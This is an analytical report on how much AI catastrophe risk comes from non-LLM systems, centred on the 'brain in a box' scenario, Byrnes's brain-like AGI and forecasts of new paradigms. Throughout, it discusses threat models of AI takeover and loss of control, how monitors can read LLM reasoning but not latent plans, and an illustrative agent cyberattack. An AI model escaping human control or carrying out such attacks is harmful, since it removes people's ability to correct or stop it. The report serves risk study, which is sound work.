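# How much AI catastrophe risk comes from systems that are not large language models: the "brain in a box" scenario

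## The scenario and the question it raises

"Brain in a box in a basement" is a name for one way artificial intelligence might lead to catastrophe. In this scenario, a small group with modest hardware uses some new method to build a single self-contained AI, which becomes superhuman before anyone outside the project has reacted. The box is the computer the AI runs on. Most current worry about AI is instead about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few large companies train LLMs in enormous data centres and sell them to the public.

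Anyone estimating the total risk of AI catastrophe has to consider how the risk from LLMs relates to the risk from other kinds of AI. If LLM agents (LLMs that carry out tasks by themselves) turn out to be less dangerous than many researchers feared, does the total risk fall, or does much of it move to other kinds of AI?

People still dispute the supposition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, though it recommends continued monitoring. Two months earlier, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. Even a reader who fully accepts the October review still has to decide what to believe about systems that are not LLMs.

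### The terms

Developers first train an LLM to predict human text, often with images added. This is imitative learning, in which the model learns to output what a person would have output in the same context. Later stages often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from a reward signal which actions lead to success. To turn the model into an LLM agent, a developer writes a program that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser, and feeds each result back in, so that it can pursue a task over many steps. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* gives an early description of this design, in which the agent's goals are stored in a file in ordinary language, and argues that such agents are predictable enough to make a catastrophe less likely.

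Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do what capable humans do across domains. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans in essentially all of them. People disagree about what an AI must be able to do to count as AGI. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues to AI safety, sets a high bar in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). His AGI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. He cares most about the ability to work out unfamiliar things unaided, so an AGI might know little about a subject when first asked about it.

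Takeoff is the transition from AI with little impact to ASI. It is sharp if it takes weeks or months, and local if it happens inside one project.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI that acts against their interests. Published definitions differ in how hard it must be to regain control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts cases where doing so is "either extremely costly or impossible", while the Singapore Consensus definition requires only that there be "no clear path" to it. Neither definition mentions language models, so losing control of a brain in a box would qualify under both.

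P(doom), a term that began partly as a joke, is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. This differs from the probability of losing control of AI. A note in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction; humanity might survive in a marginal role, no longer running the world. People could also deliberately cause a catastrophe with an AI that obeyed them throughout. Forecasters also have different time spans in mind, often without stating them.

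### Where the phrase came from

The earliest use of the phrase traced so far in the circle of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from June 2011. Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, following their long exchange of blog posts in 2008. In the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he uses the phrase, credits it to somebody else, and adds, "I love that phrase, so I stole it." A listener's separate *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* has nearly the same words. The phrase is therefore older than the debate, and its inventor remains unnamed.

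In Yudkowsky's version, a programming team much like the hopeful AI teams of the day finds some deep new insights and combines them with published ones. After working in a basement for a while, the team builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at making the next, and an "intelligence explosion" follows. Hanson's restatement emphasized how large a jump this requires, since the AI starts out hardly able to do anything and within a short time outcompetes the entire rest of the world. He called this "a small chance that's worth looking into and protecting against", and said that he disagreed with people who thought it the most likely outcome.

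The "brain" in this early version was not meant to resemble a human brain. When an audience member asked about an artificial human brain that ran too slowly to be a threat, Yudkowsky answered that nobody should want to copy such a bad design, and that he hoped to build something that worked better because it was unlike a human.

LLMs then made the whole picture unfashionable. The most capable systems came from large companies with huge data centres, and they improved in steps that the public could watch. Byrnes revived the scenario on 23 June 2025 with *Foom & Doom 1*, where he reported that most safety researchers now placed it somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". (That is his impression of the field; he cites no survey.)

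Byrnes's version differs from Yudkowsky's in two respects. First, Byrnes expects "brain-like AGI", which would learn the way the human brain learns without copying any particular person's brain. Second, the AI does not have to improve itself. Yudkowsky's explosion depended on an AI rewriting its own code, whereas Byrnes thinks that an AI good enough at AI research to do that would already be good at nearly everything else, so the controversial part of the story would be over. Self-improvement might still shorten the final stage. An argument that AI cannot usefully redesign itself therefore counts heavily against Yudkowsky's 2011 version and much less against Byrnes's 2025 version.

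### Six claims in one picture

The scenario includes six claims besides self-improvement. People tend to accept or reject them together, but each could be true while the others are false.

- A small group builds the system. A handful of researchers at a large company might have the decisive idea and then train the system in the company's biggest data centre, over several years, with regulators looking on.
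- It needs little hardware. Low cost does not keep a project small or solitary. Byrnes himself expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train an ASI. A cheap method might also improve slowly, if the hard part were ideas.
- It learns by a new method. The next paradigm (a family of AI methods sharing one basic way of learning) could turn out as hungry for computation as LLMs are, and could spend a decade as an ordinary commercial product before it passed human ability.
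- It jumps from unimpressive to superhuman. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* also expect the world to change radically within months, but they get there with LLMs, large companies and a vast amount of automated research. Byrnes notes that he agrees with them about the speed and hardly at all about the route.
- The world is unprepared. Governments could ignore ten years of clear warnings from slowly improving LLM agents. Conversely, a sudden jump might land in a world that had taken the possibility seriously and made its preparations, which is what Byrnes wants people to start on now.
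- Its goals are indifferent to humans. Power and indifference are separate properties. Yudkowsky told Hanson as much in a 2008 comment: a single mind more powerful than every other could still be friendly, if it did not go around killing people or ordering them about. An expensive and closely watched LLM agent, for its part, might have terrible goals.

The six claims are separate but not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply them. Byrnes derives most of them from one premise, that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which LLMs lack and which somebody will eventually find. If the core is simple, a few people can find it. If it also runs on little hardware, they don't need large investors and have no reason to rush out a product. And if little work separates the first impressive result from ASI, the rest of the world has hardly any time to notice.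 A reader's probabilities for several of the claims should therefore rise or fall together, depending on whether the reader accepts the premise. The claim about goals is less closely tied to the others, and Byrnes argues for it separately in a second essay.

The full "brain in a box" scenario is also narrower than the risk from non-LLM systems as a whole. A non-LLM system that a rich company trained at great expense, and that took five years to surpass human ability, would not fit the scenario but could still cause a catastrophe. Someone who finds the basement version absurd has ruled out only that version, and the others need separate probability estimates.

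### What it means for risk to move

Otto Barten, who argues for regulation against extinction risk from AI, wrote in a short forum post on 18 September 2025 that he now thought a takeover by LLM agents significantly less likely than before, mainly because of the limits of LLMs and the intentions of the companies. In *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control...* (2025), he concludes that his P(doom) had "shifted somewhat to non-LLM approaches" and that the brain in a box was now a large source of it. He gives no figures.

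"Shifted" can mean two things, and invented numbers help to separate them. Say a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from LLM agents and, if that does not happen, a 10 percent chance of a later one from a non-LLM system. The non-LLM route then contributes 10 percent of the remaining 80, or 8 percentage points, for a total of 28 percent. Now suppose good news about LLM agents lowers the 20 percent to 5. The non-LLM route then contributes 10 percent of 95, or 9.5 points, for a total of 14.5 percent. The total risk has roughly halved, but the non-LLM share of it has risen from 29 percent to 66 percent, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about non-LLM systems.

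In this weak sense of "move", the worlds that escape one danger remain exposed to the other. Barten's post fits this sense, since he states that his reasons don't bear on the chance of losing control over non-LLM systems. In the strong sense, the 10 percent itself goes up, which could happen if disappointment with LLMs sent money and talented people to other methods. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, guessed that building larger models and finding better algorithms compete for effort, so that less of one brings more of the other. If he is right, an LLM slowdown would reduce risk less than it seems to. The figure could also go down, for instance if capable and well-behaved LLM agents helped people guard against whatever came next.

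In the same essay, Byrnes complained about people who skip this step and go straight from "LLMs will not get there" to "worry about AI is misplaced". One of his examples is a post by Sarah Constantin titled "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agreed that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that making an AI value human life is hard and perhaps impossible. She denied only that it would happen soon and through larger LLMs. Byrnes thought she should have picked another title, and he points out that the worry is much older than LLMs. He also noticed the opposite inconsistency among safety researchers. When asked, some would put a probability of 50 percent or more on a quite different kind of AI, but they still talk and plan as if LLMs were the only possibility.

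Someone who doubts LLMs can still expect them to keep improving at many things, because they might still lack some ability that an AI needs to transform the world. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau". He wrote that chess engines get stronger with every release but are not going to take over the world.

### The judgements a forecaster has to make

To estimate a probability, a forecaster has to answer a series of questions, and the early answers affect the later ones.

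1. Which systems count as non-LLM, and how soon could one work? Barten puts "vastly improved" LLMs on the same side of the line as the brain in a box, and other people would not. Where the line falls can change the estimate as much as any evidence does.
2. How dangerous can LLM agents become? If they can cause a catastrophe by themselves, they may do it before anything else has the chance.
3. How much computing power would a non-LLM system need? On this depends who could build one, and whether anyone else could see them doing it.
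4. How fast would it pass human ability, counting from the moment when outsiders first took it seriously?
5. Would its goals be safe, given how it learns and how much time its builders had for testing?
6. Could it take control, against people, institutions and other AI systems that would resist?
7. What total do the answers give once their dependence on one another is taken into account, and which research and policy choices does that total change?

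## Deciding which systems count as non-LLM, and how soon one could work

A non-LLM system is an AI whose competence does not come mainly from imitating human text. But many existing and proposed systems combine methods. An LLM agent may have learned partly by trial and error, and a robot that learned from video may still take instructions in English. How forecasters classify these systems changes the share of risk they assign to non-LLM systems, so they need to classify them before estimating how soon a non-LLM system could work.

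### A sorting rule

Whether a system counts as non-LLM should depend on where its competence comes from. One test is how capable the system would be if it were retrained without any human text. An LLM would learn almost nothing, while AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play board games purely by having it play against itself, would be just as strong. The distinction matters for risk because people have years of evidence about how systems trained on text behave, what they cost and how fast they improve, and much of it doesn't apply to a system that learned in some other way.

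Two more properties affect how far the evidence carries over, although neither changes the label.

- Whether the system keeps learning in use. An LLM's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) normally stay fixed after release, so a safety test examines the same network that customers get. If a system goes on learning, the testers have only examined an earlier version of it.
- Whether people can read its reasoning. LLMs work through long problems largely in written words, which a person or a monitoring program can inspect. A system that plans in its own numerical code offers nothing comparable.

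A company could modify an LLM to learn continually, or to reason in numerical vectors instead of words, and it would still get most of its knowledge from text. This report would therefore still count it as an LLM, but the track record of ordinary LLMs would be weaker evidence about it.

LLMs trained heavily with RL are also hard to classify. Companies now train LLMs for long periods on tasks with checkable answers, and some of the skills they learn appear in no human document. But RL can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds, and a network that starts from random output would hardly ever write a working program. Pretraining on text makes the RL possible, so these systems count as LLMs. So does AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that learned by trial and error but started from a pretrained language model. Byrnes draws the line in the same place, since his claim in *Foom & Doom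 1* that LLMs will never reach ASI explicitly covers versions with RL, images and scaffolding. A system would no longer count as an LLM if its developers used text only for a brief warm start and its dangerous skills had no weaker forerunner in the pretrained model.

An LLM joined to a world model is harder to classify. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses "world model" to mean something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (reported in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Suppose a household robot has both parts. If the LLM decides what to do and uses the world model only to check that a cup will not fall, the robot belongs with LLMs. If the LLM only turns "tidy the kitchen" into a goal, and the world model's predictions determine every action after that, the robot is a non-LLM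 system. One test is whether swapping in a much weaker LLM would make the robot plan badly or only converse badly.

A system built with a new learning method still counts as non-LLM even if LLM agents discovered the method, because the label depends on how the system learned. Who discovered the method does affect how soon such a system could work and how closely its risk is tied to the risk from LLMs. New network designs that learn from the same mass of text, such as diffusion language models, still count as LLMs here, as do the "vastly improved" LLMs that Barten groups with the brain in a box.

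### World models that predict in the abstract

LeCun launched his company, AMI Labs, in March 2026 to get past the limits of LLMs, according to Fortune (2026). It reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun favours the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which he co-wrote, is one published version, and *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), an October robotics paper, uses it for planning.

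1. An encoder turns what the robot observes into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the scene.
2. A predictor takes that embedding and a possible action, and outputs the embedding it expects next.
3. The predictor runs again on its own output, which gives an imagined future several actions long.
4. A planner compares the imagined embeddings with the embedding of the goal, and so can choose actions that lead towards it.

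Training minimises ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E), where o is an observation, a is the robot's action, o′ is what the robot observed next, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term measures how far the predicted embedding was from the real one. The second is a penalty with strength λ. Without it, the encoder could give every scene the same embedding, and the predictor would make no errors despite having learned nothing.

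Most other world models generate the future as video. LeCun argued that this is a mistake in a September 2026 lecture at a computer vision conference, published in Chinese as Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. If a camera films the corner of a room, a model can't predict from the current frame whether somebody is about to walk in. JEPA's encoder can discard such details and keep what is predictable. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that this approach is also faster. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which came out of LeCun's earlier work there, needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated video.

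In the same lecture, LeCun compared the amount of text on the internet with the amount of visual data a child receives. All the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has received about as much through two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. (This assumes about 16,000 waking hours. Leiphone gives 60,000, which is more hours than there are in four years.) The comparison is a reason to train on video, but it doesn't show that a child receives as much useful information as the internet holds, because successive moments of vision are extremely repetitive.

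The results so far are modest. Triggs (2026) reports in *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?* that V-JEPA 2-AC completed 65 to 80 percent of laboratory tasks that involved picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down in unfamiliar places. The model had already trained on video of robots, and Triggs adds that JEPA does not avoid the need for data. JEPA is clearly non-LLM under the sorting rule, and its plans are unreadable, but the versions described above learn from a fixed dataset rather than during use, and they are far from able to found a company.

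### Learning from reward and experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a "superlearner" that starts with no human data and learns only from the consequences of its actions in simulated worlds. This description comes from *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, so their enthusiasm needs discounting. Their main evidence is a real result. When DeepMind stopped using human games in training and relied wholly on self-play, the program's rating rose from about 3,700 to above 5,000.

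But Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules fully specify the game, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of games quickly, and every game ends in a clear win or loss. No comparable simulator exists for running a business or a laboratory. Ineffable has to build its simulated worlds first, and if they leave out something important about the real world, the superlearner will not learn it.

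Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round. Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) that it has since hired four of David Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its plan to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres. If Ineffable succeeds on those terms, it will have built a dangerous non-LLM system with far more money and hardware than a basement project would have.

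Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, is aiming for something closer to the original picture. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left the programmer John Carmack's company to start Oak Lab, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* calls a boutique firm. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes his view that deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need a thorough reworking. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the same two investors who described Silver's superlearner, the founders say they are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

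Sutton had outlined a design a year earlier in *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract published by the Canadian institute Amii. The agent it describes learns a model of its world and plans with it, and every component learns continually. Each weight has its own learning speed, which the system adjusts as it goes, and the agent keeps building new abstractions out of old ones. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new overwrites what it knew. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "totally curable". But by his own account, parts of the design depend on solving continual deep learning first, and for others he has ideas but no specific proposal. So far, Oak Lab resembles the basement scenario mainly in its ambitions.

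The firms differ a lot in how much they reveal. LeCun and Sutton both lecture and publish. Ineffable has released no papers, demonstrations, benchmark results or timetable, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. When Kahn asked about the new hires, the company confirmed them and declined to comment further. Outsiders know its directors, investors, chip supplier and some of the jobs it advertises, including one for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", but they don't know whether anything works. The company would be silent whether its research was failing, going slowly or going very well, so its silence isn't evidence of progress.

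FutureSearch puts the median date for Ineffable's first public result at November 2027, with a 22 percent chance of no such result by the end of 2028. The most likely setting is a game or simulated environment, at 51 percent. Its median date for a frontier model from the company is March 2034, and the article concludes from this that Ineffable has no chance of being relevant. That may be right commercially, but 2034 is early for someone estimating catastrophe risk over the next few decades.

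### Small reasoners and a failed forecast

The most precise public prediction about non-LLM systems came from a much cheaper line of research. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from a small company, Sapient, passes its internal state through the same network many times before it answers. One part updates slowly and makes the overall plan, while another updates quickly and works out the details. The Tiny Recursive Model, which a Samsung researcher published in October 2025, simplified this to a single network with about 7 million parameters (adjustable weights) that repeatedly corrects its answer.

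HRM had 27 million parameters. It trained on about 1,000 examples, without any pretraining on text, and got strong results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In July 2025 a forum writer using the name testingthewaters took this as a warning, in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*. The post gave a probability of about 75 percent that, before 1 February 2026, somebody would release a model that met four conditions:

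- It would not adapt or copy a pretrained transformer, the type of network inside LLMs.
- It would come out of HRM or related research.
- It would match or surpass GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in language.
- It would have between a tenth and a hundredth of GPT-4's parameters, or fewer.

The author started by comparing how LLMs and people learn. LLM developers train a network on random samples from a huge collection, then stop its learning and release it. People learn continuously, from each experience in turn, with a brain that uses as much energy as a light bulb. The author argued that several new designs were closing this gap by learning more from each example. He or she considered HRM the most promising because it beat a commercial LLM that supposedly had 3,700 times as many parameters, and expected that even if most of that advantage vanished at larger scale, enough would remain to make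 a new paradigm.

Commenters found the weak point quickly. HRM had trained on the worked examples from the very puzzles that later tested it, in altered versions. That was within the rules, but it made the comparison with a general-purpose LLM much less impressive. Another group's network had scored 20 percent after training on nothing but the single puzzle in front of it, against HRM's 40. One commenter pointed out that AlphaZero probably had a similar number of parameters, about 23 million, and nobody concluded from its skill at Go that it was about to learn English. Another worked out that 27 million parameters take up some 54 megabytes, too little to hold much knowledge of the world. (The author replied that the language model would of course be bigger.)

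ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then published its own analysis. Commenters summarised it as finding that an ordinary transformer did about as well as HRM's special design, and that most of the benefit came from the training process. Case and Danger later wrote a puzzle solver with no neural network, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The solver scored 13.33 percent on the public set of the harder ARC-AGI-2, for a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. Evidently, a program can solve some of these puzzles cheaply without anything like general ability.

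A prediction market on the forecast stood at 12 percent and later at 9. This isn't quite an estimate of the same event, because the market's question was specifically about an HRM-based model. A commenter also warned that such low prices are imprecise, since betting against an unlikely event ties up money for little gain. Still, no model that clearly met all four conditions seems to have appeared by the deadline, so the market was far closer than the author, who conceded after the ARC Prize analysis and the release of GPT-5 that the predictions had become less likely.

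The miss should count heavily against the idea that this research was nearly mature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader had given even odds to the author's view, on which a qualifying model had a 75 percent chance of arriving within six months, and a sceptical view, on which it had a 2 percent chance. After six months without one, the reader should give the author's view only about 20 percent. The miss is no evidence against somebody like Byrnes, who did not expect anything so soon. Even a hit would have been weaker evidence about non-LLM systems than the forecast's author supposed, because a larger HRM that learned language by training on human text would count under the sorting rule as an LLM with continual learning added.

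### The argument from the human cortex

Brain-like AGI has no prototype. Byrnes's case for expecting it, in *Foom & Doom 1*, starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and thinks it is all more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. A reader who rejects this can still argue from the brain as a whole. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet with that one design, unchanged, humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

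Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories give conflicting accounts of what each layer is for, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would let somebody write a program that does what the cortex does, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

This is a good argument that such an algorithm exists. Neuroscientists could dispute how uniform the cortex is, but the fallback argument about the whole brain doesn't depend on that. It is a much weaker argument about when researchers will find the algorithm, because a design can be short enough to fit in the genome and still be very hard to find. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to search with. Byrnes himself notes that researchers haven't found the algorithm despite decades of work and billions of dollars.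 He estimates that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, counted from mid-2025, and adds "but who knows really". He bases that range on his judgement of the field, not on the argument about the cortex.

One objection is that if a far better method existed, somebody would have found it by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff speeds in 2021. Byrnes accepts that technologies with huge profit potential rarely sit undiscovered for years and then suddenly leap ahead, but he gives wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, with some hesitation, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. He also cites the study of cause and effect in statistics, which stayed confused for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

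One of Byrnes's comparisons was with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had solved it, even though a solution would have earned a million dollars and lasting fame. Byrnes imagined an objector saying that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions on it, as they had on AI, and he answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily."

The hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, so it is no longer an example of an unsolved problem. The proof strengthens part of the analogy, because 167 years of failed attempts turned out to be no sign that there was nothing to find. It also partly supports the imagined objector, since it came after companies had spent billions, though on AI in general rather than on this problem. Byrnes wanted the comparison to suggest that a long-sought answer can be simple in hindsight, but the proof supports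 that only if mathematicians can reduce it to something short. The proof has the most bearing on a question he had treated as secondary, which is whether AI will do the discovering.

### Counting from past breakthroughs

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate when a new AI paradigm would arrive, without using any theory of the brain. His essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* responds to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last, at the median, as long again as it has lasted already. The transformer dates from 2017, nine years before the essay, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance as large as that should take about sixteen more years.

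Under the law, if t years have passed since the last advance, the chance of another within the next s years is s/(t + s). Setting this to 25 percent gives s = t/3, which is three years if the last advance was the transformer and a little over five if it was deep learning. Alexander's arithmetic is right, and he concludes that even people who insist a new paradigm is needed should put a 25 percent chance on one arriving within three to five years.

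The result depends heavily on which past advance serves as the comparison. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, the basic layered network, which he dates to 1967. If the missing idea is that fundamental, the same formula gives very different numbers.

| Yardstick | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
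| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 53% | 74% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 38% | 61% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 14% | 30% |

Byrnes has in mind a system that differs from LLMs more deeply than LLMs differ from the networks before them, so the lower rows fit his view better than the top one. The formula also spreads its probability far more widely than he does. With either of Alexander's yardsticks, it puts only about 37 percent of its probability between 5 and 25 years from now, where Byrnes says the answer "probably" lies.

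*New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers the objection that later ideas might be harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. Alexander answers that fields also gain researchers, that the two effects usually cancel, and that AI research has grown so fast that Lindy's law should, if anything, predict a new paradigm too late. But he also says that the big laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, most of those extra researchers are not looking for one. Billion-dollar start-ups like AMI and Ineffable partly make up for this, but it is hard to know how much.

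The other objection is that a new idea takes years to reach full use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, which the industry would not have to repeat. This holds if the new method runs well on existing chips and someone who has many of them believes in it early. A method that needs little hardware would avoid the problem.

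He leaves open the larger question of whether the advance would be enough for AGI. The formula estimates when an advance as big as the transformer will come, but such an advance might still fall short, as Byrnes thinks the transformer did. A forecaster therefore has to multiply the formula's probability by the chance that the new idea is enough. If that chance is one half, which is only a guess, the figures in the ten-year column fall to between 7 and 26 percent. Byrnes's range gives a similar result. If "probably" means 80 percent, spread evenly from 2030 to 2050, about 24 percent falls before the end of 2036. So 10 to 25 percent is a reasonable starting range for a non-LLM system reaching AGI within ten years, though 5 or 40 percent would not be obviously wrong.

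### Whether LLM agents would find the method first

Many researchers would accept that a new paradigm is coming but say that LLM agents will discover it, as part of AI speeding up AI research. Byrnes disagrees in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects LLMs to help the discoverers in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. He also doubts that it matters much whether LLMs make the discovery, because he wants to discuss what happens after the shift. He thinks the world before it is the lesser problem and already has plenty of people working on it.

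His comparison with search engines was easier to defend in June 2025. No search engine has proved a famous conjecture, but the Riemann proof shows that AI can contribute to discoveries that had eluded generations of experts. New learning methods look like a suitable target for AI in one respect, because an agent can test thousands of them on small problems with little compute.

New learning methods are less suited to a search by AI agents than proofs are, because they are harder to check. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can establish that a proof is correct, but a learning method that does well on a small problem may be useless on a large one. HRM is a recent example of how results can mislead. Its high score was real, but it took a separate team with well-chosen comparisons to find that the new design had little to do with it. Agents searching at scale would produce many results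 like this. A person or an AI would then have to choose which ones justify an expensive test, and the companies with the most agents have the strongest reasons to use them for improving LLMs. Agents will probably do much of the work behind any new paradigm, but it is less certain that they will find it without people directing them.

AI agents could make the basement scenario less likely, because a large company with a hundred thousand of them has a better chance than before of making the breakthrough ahead of a few people with a clever idea. But they could also make it more likely, because a group of five can rent agents to do the work of a research staff.

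The arrival date of a non-LLM system also depends on how good LLM agents become. A forecaster might put the chance of such a system arriving within ten years at 30 percent if agents learn to do original research and 10 percent if they do not. If LLMs disappoint, money and talent could still move to other methods, as Byrnes expects, but those methods would have to be developed without the LLM agents that could have been their fastest researchers.

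## Judging how dangerous LLM agents can become

The non-LLM share of the total risk depends on how large the LLM risk is, as the invented figures in the first section showed. In September 2025 Barten gave five reasons for putting the LLM risk low:

- LLM agents would stop improving at roughly the level of a smart human.
- They would find it hard to improve themselves.
- Takeoff would be slow.
- AI companies no longer planned for an AI to take over.
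- Only a few actors, he hoped, could remove the safety measures.

Barten's views on self-improvement and takeoff depend on the ceiling, so anyone who rejects it should also be less confident in those views. Events over the following fourteen months provided strong evidence against the ceiling as he stated it, although a narrower version remains defensible.

### A ceiling near human ability

Barten thought that LLM agents would level off at about the ability of a smart human, even if developers stopped them from hallucinating (confidently making false statements). An agent at that level could not invent a radically new technology and overpower everybody with it, as in Yudkowsky's takeover stories. Barten expected LLMs to produce some new science, but slowly, under supervision, and with the results going to people.

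This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. Four weeks earlier, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had reviewed arguments that a big increase in RL would bring very fast progress that year, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Developers had made that increase and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, but progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

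A commenter on Barten's post objected that LLM ability is uneven. LLMs had already reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but they handled long documents worse than people do. Barten agreed, and noted that a calculator is also superhuman at some things. He was not convinced that LLM ability as a whole would rise above the level needed for a takeover, and he admitted that nobody knows what that level is. The risk depends on whether LLMs pass that level, which is a different question from whether they pass human ability and is much harder to check.

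### Byrnes's case for a limit

Byrnes has a more technical argument, which he developed on the forum LessWrong during 2026. It starts from how much information each kind of training supplies. In pretraining, the model predicts every token of a text (a token is a word or part of one), and each prediction produces a correction. In RL on tasks with checkable answers, the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its outcome carries on average

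H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit when p is a half, and about 0.08 bits when p is 1 percent. Byrnes reckoned that RL could take up half of the training computation and still supply only about 0.01 percent of the information.

Byrnes also compared the stages by how much each raises the chance of success. In his made-up example, a network with random weights has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task, pretraining raises this to 0.1 percent, and RL raises it to 90 percent. In base-2 logarithms, the improvement is 322 bits from pretraining and 10 from RL. He concluded that RL's contribution is large, but that of imitative learning is far larger.

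Byrnes's evidence includes the reasoning that LLMs write out before they answer. Rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep this text readable, so the text should have drifted towards gibberish if RL had thoroughly remade the models. It has become odd in places, but people can still mostly follow it. He also cites experiments in which a model without RL could usually solve the same problems as its RL-trained version within about a thousand attempts. Another experiment suggested that RL mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, such as backtracking or re-examining an assumption. He warns that these experiments all used open models that are now out of date.

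One group, Liu and colleagues, reported the opposite in 2025. They found problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts and the RL-trained version did solve. Byrnes doubts that this shows a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the original model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is

0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

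so it will fail in any number of attempts that a laboratory could pay for. If RL raises the success rate to 95 percent per step, the chance becomes

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or better than one in three. The model has gone from hopeless to fairly good without learning a single step that it could not already take.

The arithmetic is right but not very reassuring about risk. If the 20 steps made up a cyberattack, the victim would be harmed just as much even though the agent had known every step beforehand. The gain is only a little over 3 bits per step, about 65 in all, but it separates an agent that can't carry out the attack from one that often can.

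### Learning that the weights do not keep

Byrnes puts more weight on what happens after training. His thought experiment involves a deep Q network, an older kind of RL system that learns to play Atari games by adjusting its weights as it plays. Developers train a transformer to predict the network's next move over a million rounds of learning, then freeze the transformer's weights, as they do with an LLM. To keep improving as the original would have, the frozen transformer would need to work out, in its temporary activity alone, the effects of a million changes to the other network's weights. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes thinks no real transformer can.

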